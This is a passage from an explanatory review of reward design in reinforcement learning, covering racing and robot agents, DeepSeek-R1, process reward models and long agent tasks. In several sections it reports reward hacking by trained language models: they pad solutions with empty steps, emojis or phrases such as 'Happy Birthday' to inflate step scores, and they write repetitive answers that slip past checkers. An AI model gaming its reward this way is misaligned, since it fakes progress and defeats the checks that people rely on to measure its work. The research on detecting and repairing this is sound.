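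The collision penalties are a different kind of reward. Racing rules require sportsmanship, but human judges decide what counts as a foul, and the game records only that two cars touched. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the penalty, the agent became more aggressive, and test drivers and judges considered it much too unsportsmanlike. More compute wouldn't solve this, because an agent rewarded only for its finishing position has no reason to avoid a collision that helps it win. In principle, a judge's verdict after each race could replace the penalties, but it would then be part of the outcome reward.

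Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, note that rewards for racing agents became more complex once the agents had to race other cars and respect the sport's rules. They asked a language model to write such a reward as code instead of writing it by hand. They gave the model a list of available measurements and a one-sentence request to win races while following the rules and behaving well. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten rewards, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model compared the agents' driving and picked the best, and a person wrote comments on that agent for the next round.

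The team repeated this process ten times, and three of the resulting agents finished in better positions on average than Gran Turismo Sophy. All ten stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track. When a language model also wrote the comments, only three of ten agents stayed within those limits. How well an agent raced had little to do with how closely its generated reward matched Sophy's, so quite different shaped rewards can work. This system removed most of the manual work of reward design, but the agents still learned from a shaped reward. The knowledge in that reward now came from a language model trained on human writing and from one person's comments.

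### Turning failed robot attempts into successes

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), one of the best-known robotics results in favour of outcome rewards, trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and pick up a box and move it to a point in the air. The reward was −1 at every step when the object was away from the target and 0 when it was close enough. An untrained arm almost never gets the object to the target, so nearly all its attempts receive the same low reward.

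Their method gives failed attempts a second use:

1. The robot tries to push the box to point A, but the box ends up at point B. Every step earns −1.
2. The training program stores the attempt with A as its goal.
3. It stores a second copy with B as the goal and recalculates the rewards. The steps that leave the box at B now earn 0.
4. The algorithm trains on both copies. The policy receives the goal as an input, so it learns which movements bring a box to B, and with enough different goals it also learns to reach A.

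The method needs an algorithm that can learn from attempts made for another purpose, and a reward that the program can calculate for any goal. In a small experiment, the agent had to turn one row of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. A standard algorithm could solve rows of up to 13 digits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. A row of 50 digits has about 10^15 possible patterns.

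On the three robot tasks, the algorithm failed without relabelling and succeeded almost every time with it. It had extra help on the pick-and-place task, where half the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the robot could learn without this help if some of the targets were on the table. In both versions, some attempts were much easier than the full task. The tasks were also fairly short, with a discount horizon of only 50 decisions, so the results don't show whether outcome rewards work over thousands of steps.

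The team then replaced the binary reward with one based on distance:

reward = λ|g − s|^p − |g − s′|^p

Here g is the target, s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and p is an exponent. With λ = 1 the robot is rewarded for bringing the object closer, and with λ = 0 it is penalized for the distance that remains. No version solved any of the three tasks, even with relabelling.

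Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons, the first being that distance is not the same as success. Suppose an attempt succeeds if the box stops within 7 cm of the target. A policy that always stops 8 cm away has an average squared distance of 64 cm². A policy that hits the target exactly 80% of the time and misses by 30 cm otherwise averages 180 cm², so the policy that never succeeds scores higher under a reward based on squared distance.

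The other reason is that a distance reward can discourage exploration. If the box is 20 cm from the target, a clumsy push might be equally likely to bring it 5 cm closer or knock it 10 cm further away. The average distance after the push is 22.5 cm, so the robot does better by leaving the box alone. The researchers saw robots learn not to touch the box. Under the binary reward, a bad push earns the same reward as doing nothing, so the robot loses nothing by trying.

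These results don't show that shaping is harmful in general. The distance reward replaced the success reward, so the experiment didn't test adding a potential-based bonus. The choice of goals for relabelling also matters. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) took half of these goals from later in the same attempt and half at random from all possible goals. With this mix, distance rewards worked reasonably well on the same kind of robot tasks, although binary rewards still did best.

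Relabelling could also apply to some language-agent tasks. An itinerary that costs $1,700 fails a request with a $1,500 budget, but it may be a correct answer to a request with a $1,700 budget. Relabelling is less useful when no user would want the failed result, such as a program that crashes.

### Robots with a pretrained starting point

Newer robot systems can start from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models have usually learned from many demonstrations, so they may complete some tasks before any reinforcement learning. SimpleVLA-RL, published in 2025, trains such a model further, rewarding only success. If the model starts with a 40% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 98% of the time, compared with 57% if it starts at 10%.

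In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) used a large pretrained model as a temporary guide. Because large models react slowly, the team trained a small, fast controller from scratch. The large model, which succeeded on about 40% of attempts by itself, suggested a movement a few times per attempt, and an extra training term pulled the controller toward the suggested direction. The controller learned from the reward how far to move. The suggestions stopped permanently once the controller's rewards had clearly begun to rise.

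The team weakened the rewards of standard simulated tasks, for example by rewarding the robot only for picking up an object. Across nine versions of the tasks, PPO averaged a 34% success rate without hints and 78% with them after a fixed amount of training. On one pick-and-place version, hints raised the rate from 0% to 66%. On two other versions PPO did slightly better without them, and results varied widely between repeated runs. Nearly all of the average benefit disappeared when PPO imitated the size of the suggested movements as well as their direction.

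In a separate test, the tasks were ten times longer. PPO alone had a success rate of 0%, while a controller that received hints throughout training reached 40%. With a weaker guide that succeeded only about 10% of the time, the rate was 8%. Moroncelli and colleagues did not test whether hints could be withdrawn on these longer tasks. On the shorter ones, the hints were a temporary aid, as the scaffold view describes, but they came from a pretrained model rather than a hand-written reward. The controller also outperformed its guide on a real robot, completing 80% of pick-and-place trials compared with the guide's 40%.

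### Exceptions to the pattern

A high starting success rate explains why AlphaStar could learn from wins and losses after imitating people, and why a pretrained robot model can learn from success alone. Self-play against an equal opponent also makes wins common, but only if weak players can finish the game. That may be why it didn't have this effect in StarCraft II and Capture the Flag, where beginners rarely produce a winner. In Go, the rules give a result for any final position, and in Dota 2 the creeps attack the enemy base on their own. But two StarCraft players who can't destroy a base will draw, as will two teams that can't capture a flag, and a draw earns both sides zero.

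Frequent rewards didn't guarantee learning either. The 2017 StarCraft agents trained on the game's running score could not beat the easiest opponent, and the robot arm trained on distance rewards solved none of its tasks. A dense reward helps only if it encourages behaviour that the agent can discover and that leads to success.

Gran Turismo Sophy is a different kind of exception. It learned to get around the track within a few hours, so it didn't lack early success, but removing the passing bonus or the collision penalties still made the champion-level version worse. Designers may be able to remove a reward that only helps an agent find its first successes, but if a reward expresses part of the goal, they can remove it only if they include that part in the outcome reward.

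## Reasoning models, laboratory reports and tests of process rewards

A language model solving a mathematics problem receives no reward before its final answer, but it writes out its reasoning, and a reader can check each step. Researchers therefore trained process reward models to score each step, and in 2023 this looked like a natural way to train better reasoners. By early 2025, companies had trained two strong reasoning models without process reward models. Smaller experiments help explain why step scores can fail in training and suggest some fixes.

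### Step scores for choosing among finished answers

In an early study, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in grade-school mathematics. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the two led to similar accuracy, but feedback on steps reduced the number of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. OpenAI trained a process reward model on these labels, and an outcome reward model only on whether each solution reached the right answer.

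A version of GPT-4 that stayed fixed throughout the experiment wrote many solutions to each test problem. A reward model ranked them, and the researchers checked the answer in the top one. With the process reward model, the top solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8%, and picking the most common answer 61.3%. The researchers trained the two reward models on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

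Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately did no reinforcement learning, so their results concern choosing among finished answers. A reward model can be good at this and still fail when used to train another model. Suppose one answer in a million contains a trick that fools the reward model. A sample of 1,860 answers, the most that OpenAI drew for any problem, would include the trick about 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning can find the trick over millions of attempts and then make it common by rewarding it.

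Selection and training also combine the scores differently. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so an extra step could never raise a solution's score. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards. If a solution has ten steps scored 0.98 each, the product is 0.82 and the sum is 9.8. Adding twenty pointless steps scored 0.9 each would lower the product to 0.10 but raise the sum to 27.8.

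### What DeepSeek removed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning models R1-Zero and R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* later that year, describes their training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with GRPO and no demonstrations of how to reason. Code computed the rewards by matching final answers to a key, running the programs the model wrote and checking the format of its responses. After 198 hours of training on 512 GPUs, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, compared with an average of 37.8% for human competitors.

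DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- General reasoning doesn't divide naturally into steps.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to collect on a large scale.
- A trained reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the process.

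DeepSeek concluded that the benefits of process reward models were too small to justify the added computation. It did find them useful for ranking finished answers, and cautioned that its failure doesn't show that the approach can't work.

DeepSeek also tried search, AlphaZero's source of dense feedback. It had the model divide answers into parts, searched over the parts with the help of a value model, and trained on the answers it found. But there are far more ways to continue a text than a chess game, and when DeepSeek limited the search, the model could get stuck on poor solutions. The value model that had to guide every step was also hard to train.

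GRPO doesn't use a critic either. DeepSeek argues that critics are poorly suited to long reasoning, because a model may later revise what it has written, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the result. In a test on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO, which does use a critic, did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called λ was at its usual value of 0.95, but came close when λ was 1. This setting controls how quickly the influence of the final result fades as training assigns credit to earlier tokens. At 0.95, the result has only 0.6% of its full weight 100 tokens earlier, and the critic's estimates make up the rest. At 1, the result keeps its full weight throughout. PPO therefore did better when it relied less on the critic's estimates.

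R1-Zero learned without search targets, a critic or step rewards, so it is a purer case of outcome-based learning than AlphaZero or OpenAI's win/loss agents in Dota 2. But it had the advantage of pretraining on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on some web pages that contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says the mathematics and code enabled the model to write plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could then select. Early in training, the model already solved about 55% of the hardest problems in MATH, and later about 90%.

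DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive, but their accuracy on the AIME did not meaningfully improve. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. However, the same kind of training also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that specialises in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. As in Clay and colleagues' experiment with the film quotation, the model's existing abilities mattered as well as its size.

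### What remained in the reward

R1-Zero's format check is a hand-written reward term, and R1 had another for staying in one language. DeepSeek tested the language term on a 7-billion-parameter model, which increasingly mixed languages when trained without it. Adding the term left mathematics scores about the same and lowered programming scores slightly. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer answers they can read. The term measures part of the goal, as the collision penalties in Gran Turismo Sophy's reward do, and checking answers against a key can't replace it.

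DeepSeek also removed a less obvious dense term from the reward. Researchers training language models with PPO usually subtract a small penalty from the reward at every token for moving away from the starting model. These penalties add up over long answers, which may discourage long reasoning. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the reward.

Unlike R1-Zero, R1 also learned from demonstrations and from trained reward models for qualities such as helpfulness. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, R1-Zero scored 17.1% and R1 34.4%. DeepSeek then used R1 to write training examples for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model that imitated them scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. At that size, a dense signal from a stronger teacher worked much better than outcome rewards,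 although much of the teacher's ability came from outcome rewards.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. Its reward included a hand-written term that favoured shorter answers. Like R1, it used no process reward model, value function or tree search. Moonshot presented leaving these out as a way to keep the method simple, whereas DeepSeek reported trying process rewards and running into problems. Kimi k1.5 is therefore not evidence of a second, independent failure of process rewards.

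Both are case reports, since neither company published a full-scale comparison of the same training with and without process rewards. DeepSeek also gave no scores from its abandoned trials. DeepSeek's published example of reward hacking involves a different kind of reward model, one that judged helpfulness. As the reward from that model rose, performance on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces fell.

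A process reward model is also harder to inspect than the hand-written terms in OpenAI Five's reward. Anyone can read the rule that 100 gold earns 0.6 and look for ways to abuse it, but a learned model has no such rule, and it may give high scores to text unlike anything in its training data. DeepSeek dropped learned step scores but kept several hand-written terms, so R1's success is only weak evidence against hand-shaped rewards.

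### How empty steps earn rewards

Gao, Xu and colleagues had already published a much smaller controlled comparison in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2 family and varied only the reward. The full training made five passes through the data.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
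| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus a process reward model | 11.2% after one pass |
| The same, with normalised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| The same, with both of the repairs described below | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model added nothing, probably because training already had access to the true answers. The process reward model made the policy worse than it had been before training because of how the team labelled steps. They had another model try to complete each partial solution eight times, and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step usually leaves a solution as easy to complete as before, so it can pass this test without contributing anything. Human labels have a similar weakness. *Reinforcement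 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that step labels show whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path.

The hacking then developed as follows:

1. The process reward model gave high scores to harmless steps. In one solution, the policy wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" without doing any of these things, and the steps scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96.
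2. PPO added the scores up, so every additional step increased the reward.
3. The policy learned to write more and shorter steps, which eventually shrank to a single word or an emoji. One step that consisted of the word "nothing" still scored 0.13.
4. The step scores came to outweigh the answer. A correct answer was worth 5 points, while the solution in this example earned 146.

An honest solution with eight steps scored 0.95 each and a correct answer would earn 12.6. At 0.12 per step, 42 empty steps are enough to offset a wrong answer.

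In their theory, Jia and colleagues identify this danger in rewarding how promising a position is instead of how much a step improves it.

Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a good step gets zero and an empty step scored 0.12 gets -0.38, so padding a solution with empty steps lowers its total reward. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The scores in between cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping, and the total for a solution is the score of its first step plus the reward for the answer. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee doesn't cover this version, because the policy chooses the first step and may learn to inflate its score. But the first step can add at most 1 point, however long the solution is.

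A fixed penalty per step and an adjustment for length were simpler precautions but less reliable. In tests on artificially padded solutions, both could still give some kinds of padding a higher score than a correct solution.

With both repairs, accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than with the answer reward alone. A gap that small could be chance in a single comparison, but Gao and colleagues found gains on nearly every measure across several models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the repaired step scores probably helped a little. The repairs mattered far more for preventing the damage from raw step scores, which had lowered the small model's accuracy by 19 points.

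### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the main fault lies in adding up the scores. Researchers who use a process reward model to choose among answers often judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The team's method, PURE, does the same in training. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its credit, and later steps receive zero. In practice, PURE approximates this by giving low scores much more weight than high ones.

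Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the other six carry it out. In the table, a step's credit is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. The last column uses a mild form of the approximation.

| Step | Score from the process reward model | Credit when scores add up | Credit under PURE |
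|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (error) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (error) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (error) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the scores are summed, training makes the planning steps more likely and everything after them less likely. The model can therefore increase its reward by planning without ever attempting the solution, and it learned to do this. Under PURE, every step becomes less likely, and the first error receives the largest penalty. An outcome reward would also discourage the whole failed solution, but it couldn't locate the error.

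The team trained its process reward model on the human labels that OpenAI had released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. When the team added up the scores for a solution's steps, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. The model's average on five benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by training step 80. The next table compares PURE with training on final answers alone. In the mixed version of PURE, a tenth of the problems came with an answer key.

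| Starting model | Before training | Final answers only | PURE, no answer key | PURE, answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

PURE also needed only about 30% as many steps as outcome-only training to reach the same accuracy. But taking the minimum only delayed reward hacking. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to exploit the process reward model at step 270, writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads a solution from left to right, so its score for such an opening couldn't reflect the lack of a solution after it. The scores in the table come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show the effects of hacking after it began. In the mixed runs, answers to 800 problems were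 enough to prevent this behaviour.

Nearly all of the mixed version's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one small test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Scores on that test move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions, so the difference is nine answers. The gains on the other two models were smaller but spread over more of the benchmarks, which makes them more convincing.

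Outcome rewards had a weakness too. In a run that combined both kinds of reward and doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Marking these solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the model began to repeat itself in ways that the team's detector missed. The process reward model also missed them because its training data contained no such examples.

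### Updating the step scores during training

Another way to limit hacking is to retrain the process reward model as the policy changes. DeepSeek considered this too costly, but Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, found a way to do it without step labels. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model to tell successful answers from failed ones and gives every token the reward

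β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under a reference model)

where β is a constant, 0.05 in these experiments. A token that the trained model considers twice as likely as the reference model does earns 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. The rewards for all the tokens in an answer add up to a single score, and training adjusts that score to predict whether the answer is correct. PRIME thus infers the value of each token from results alone, much as Jia and colleagues' regression infers prices from the totals on receipts.

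The reward formula comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). In that paper's tests on MATH, a model trained this way, using less than 1/38 of the data, did better than one trained on automatically generated step labels. Adding step labels to its training did not improve it further. PRIME avoids two of DeepSeek's objections because nobody has to define a step or judge whether it is correct.

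Cui and colleagues compared training with and without these token rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained to imitate 230,000 worked solutions. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 steps with each of four algorithms. RLOO is similar to GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others, and REINFORCE is an older and simpler method.

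| Algorithm | Outcome reward | Outcome reward plus PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |

The "outcome reward" in this comparison gave programs partial credit for the share of tests they passed. With RLOO, PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. It saved less than 60% of the computation, because each step also involves running and updating a second model.

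Updating the process reward model during training proved essential. Cui and colleagues trained one such model in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then froze it. At first it distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with high accuracy, but it became steadily worse as the policy changed. A model that started as a copy of the policy and kept learning did better, even without the extra examples. Cui and colleagues suspect that it stayed accurate because it learned only from the policy's own attempts.

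The comparison doesn't show whether PRIME does more than speed up learning. The outcome-only run stopped at 240 steps, while the PRIME run continued to 592 and reached 43.9%. Results from other teams suggest that the outcome-only run might have caught up with more training. PRIME's final model averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, and Cheng and colleagues reached 48.3% by training the same pretrained model with rewards for final answers only. The two teams used different data and slightly different tests, so the comparison between their results is rough.

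PRIME also didn't prevent learning from stalling. When Cui and colleagues applied it directly to pretrained models, without demonstrations, the models improved quickly and then levelled off after about 50 steps. They suggest that the answers may have become too similar. A token reward can rank a policy's attempts, but if they all take the same approach, it can't identify a better one.

### Process rewards after DeepSeek-R1

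DeepSeek's conclusion still holds for a fixed process reward model whose scores are summed. It is too strong as a general rule, because later tests reduced the damage by bounding the scores, updating the reward model continually or using a small number of known answers. Reward hacking remains a concern, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists padding, very short solutions and reasoning that never reaches a solution among its common forms.

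Much of the newer work gives outcomes a larger role in process rewards. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes methods that, like PRIME, produce step scores without step labels, for example from final results or from a model's assessment of its own work. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) covers Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks that makes the reward for reasoning depend on the results of running the program, so well-phrased reasoning can't make up for a program that fails.

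DeepSeek returned to learned judges in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so DeepSeek trained a verifier to look for errors and grade the whole proof, then used the grade to reward the proof writer. DeepSeek also improved the verifier by training it on new proofs that were hard to grade. The verifier examines each step, but the writer receives only one grade at the end, so this is partial credit and not a process reward. Because the outcome reward depends on a learned model, it is open to the kind of hacking that DeepSeek had warned about.

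These experiments can't show whether process rewards would have improved R1. The controlled comparisons used models with at most 7 billion parameters, on problems that take a few thousand tokens to solve. They also didn't vary the model's success rate before training while keeping the problem the same.

Clay and colleagues did so, though only for the AIME problem on which milestone credit had far outperformed the outcome reward. A language model checked for the milestones, and later milestones earned exponentially more. The team also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer, so its success rate started at zero. Its average milestone reward rose to about 0.6, so it relearned parts of the solution, but it never solved the problem. A third version, trained on the correct solution, started with a success rate of 26.6%. The outcome reward raised this to 85.9% and the milestones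 raised it to 86.7%, a difference of one answer in 128. On this problem, the process reward's advantage disappeared when the model already succeeded about a quarter of the time before training, as the scaffold view predicts.

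## Controlled comparisons on long agent tasks

Three research teams compared outcome rewards with denser ones on longer tasks in 2026. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions, which seem incompatible. Wu and colleagues concluded that rewarding only success is not good enough for travel-planning agents, while Pu and colleagues concluded that it can be enough for agents that operate apps and repair software. Fu and colleagues concluded that the training it requires grows exponentially with the length of the task.

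### Four rewards for travel planning

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 1,000 synthetic travel requests, with eight rollouts per request and five passes through the data. They compared four rewards:

- The dense reward adds up the same five scores as Zhu and colleagues' formula: two fractions of constraints satisfied and three yes-or-no scores.
- The semi-sparse reward drops the two fractions.
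- The success-only reward keeps only the score for complete success.
- The dense-to-sparse reward is dense for two passes, semi-sparse for two and success-only for the last.

Even the dense version gives partial credit only once, after the final itinerary. The table shows success rates on 1,000 test requests and average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions. The models answered these questions with a Wikipedia search tool, a task they had not been trained on.

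| Reward | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Dense to sparse | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

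Wu and colleagues call the success-only reward competitive, but they infer that outcome-only feedback is insufficient because this reward never came first at travel planning. Their table supports that inference only weakly. Success-only training trailed the best reward by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 percentage points. With 1,000 test requests, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is about 2 points, even before accounting for variation between training runs. The team reported no repeated runs with different random seeds. The semi-sparse reward also never came first, and if all four rewards were equally good, any given one would miss first place at all three sizes 42% of the time.

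Model size mattered far more than the choice of reward. Moving from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the success-only result by 27 points, while the largest gap between two rewards at any size was 5.8 points. The dense reward's advantage over the success-only reward rose from −0.7 to 0.4 to 1.9 points as models got stronger. The scaffold view predicts that it should shrink, but the changes are too small to be strong evidence against that view.

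The scores on individual constraints help explain why partial credit added so little. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with the dense reward satisfied every commonsense rule in 82.5% of its plans, compared with 76.1% for the success-only model. But the two models satisfied all the hard constraints about equally often (47.6% and 47.7%), and a plan that exceeds the budget fails even if the rest of it is sensible. The dense reward improved performance on the commonsense rules, one of the things it gave credit for, but almost none of that improvement carried over to complete trips.

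Imitation probably explains why success-only training worked at all. Assuming all requests were equally hard, it raised the chance of at least one success in a group of eight rollouts from almost zero to 44% for the smallest model, 65% for the middle one and 83% for the largest. On the same benchmark, Zhu and colleagues' success-only runs with an 8-billion-parameter model had all collapsed.

The choice of training requests had a larger effect than the choice of reward. Easy requests usually set only a budget for one traveller, while hard ones combine limits on transport, rooms and meals. Wu and colleagues used the dense-to-sparse reward to train the 3-billion-parameter model on easy, medium and hard requests separately, and on a mixture of 40% easy, 30% medium and 30% hard. The mixture produced the 49.9% success rate in the table. Training on hard requests alone became unstable and reached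 only 25.9%, so the partial credit given in the first two passes did not make up for the missing easy requests.

For the smallest model, changing how the policy explores also helped more than changing the reward. With the semi-sparse reward, standard GRPO reached 30.1%, while ARPO, which starts additional rollouts from points where the model is uncertain, reached 37.5%. At 7 billion parameters, where the team used the dense reward, ARPO did worse than GRPO. Extra exploration therefore fit the scaffold view of a temporary aid, since it helped the smallest model but not the 7-billion-parameter one. The dense reward did not fit that view.

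On the factual questions, the dense reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.2 points from its level at the start of reinforcement learning. The success-only reward lowered it by 3.2 points, and the semi-sparse reward raised it slightly. Wu and colleagues suggest that overly dense, task-specific rewards make a model fit the travel task too closely, but density alone can't explain why the success-only reward did worse than the semi-sparse one.

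### Success-only training with more attempts

Pu and colleagues argue that outcome rewards are blamed for two faults in how researchers train. The first is that small groups of rollouts often contain no success on hard tasks. The second, which they call policy drift, is that training repeatedly on a small set of tasks makes the policy's attempts more and more alike, until it hardly explores.

They tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The agent carries out a request by writing and running Python code, reads the result, and continues for dozens of turns. Unit tests then check the final state of the apps. Pu and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B, without demonstrations, and trained it on only 90 tasks. Their method, CANOPY, works as follows:

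1. The policy makes 32 rollouts of every task, or 2,880 in total. The hardest tasks stay in the set, although earlier researchers had removed them as harmful.
2. A rollout earns 1 if it passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. The system discards rollouts that failed because of a server fault.
3. The algorithm makes a single update from the whole batch and then throws the batch away, so the policy never learns from attempts by an older version of itself.
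4. The update gives equal weight to every token the agent wrote, so a long attempt that recovers from errors counts in full. A small penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model.
5. The cycle repeats 90 times. At test time, the agent may take 100 turns instead of the 50 allowed in training, and write about twice as much.

On AppWorld's standard test set, the average success rate rose from 22.8% to 79.5% under the training limits and reached 83.2% with the larger limits. The version submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9% on the standard set and 67.6% on a harder set that includes apps absent from training. Those scores put it first in February 2026. The next-best trained agent, also built on Qwen3-14B, scored 75.2% and 58.5%, but the two systems differ in much more than their rewards.

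The better evidence comes from runs where the team changed one setting and retrained from scratch. The success rates below are for the standard test set, under the limits used in training.

| Change | Success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | |
| Reward the fraction of tests passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Average over each attempt first, so long attempts count less | 74.1% | −5.4 |
| Leave out the hardest tasks | 73.5% | −6.0 |
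| Remove the penalty for leaving the starting model | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| Use 8 rollouts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Split each batch into two updates | 62.1% | −17.4 |

Giving partial credit for the fraction of tests passed did 1.8 points worse than rewarding only complete success. Pu and colleagues trained each version once and describe the difference as suggestive, so the safer conclusion is that partial credit didn't help. The travel experiments found something similar.

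The two largest differences are harder to interpret. The run with eight rollouts per task trained on a quarter as many attempts, so its result may reflect smaller groups, less data, or both. Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal computation the most important check still to make. The other difference comes from splitting the batch, which means the second update uses slightly outdated data, but also doubles the number of updates and makes each one noisier.

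The table also has no run that combines partial credit with eight rollouts, which would best test their explanation of earlier results. They argue that partial credit looked necessary because other teams used too few rollouts, but they tried it only with 32. If they are right, partial credit should recover much of the 16 points lost with eight rollouts. The travel study used groups of eight, and its dense reward beat its success-only reward by at most 1.9 points. Partial credit may therefore do little for small groups when the starting model already succeeds on 7% to 20% of requests.

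CANOPY has few components, but its main run took 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours to learn from 90 tasks. The run also depended on a pretrained model that already completed more than a fifth of the test tasks. The penalty for diverging from the starting model applies to every token, so it is a dense signal of a kind, but it doesn't measure whether an action brings the task closer to completion.

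Reliable checking was at least as important. Similar runs levelled off near 47% before the team stabilised its servers and reached 73% to 74% afterwards. A crashed server can cause a correct attempt to be scored as a failure, and an outcome-only reward includes no other signal to offset the error. A researcher who saw only the 47% plateau might easily have blamed sparse rewards.

The team then applied the same principles to software repair, training Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks with 16 rollouts each. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. None of the training tasks came from a code repository that appears in the test. The reward was nearly binary, with a small amount of partial credit for producing something testable. A patch that failed its tests earned 0, while a crash, a timeout, or a missing or unusable patch earned −0.2. Pu and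 colleagues did not train a version with a denser reward on these tasks, so we can't tell from this result whether one would have done better.

### Ranking failed attempts

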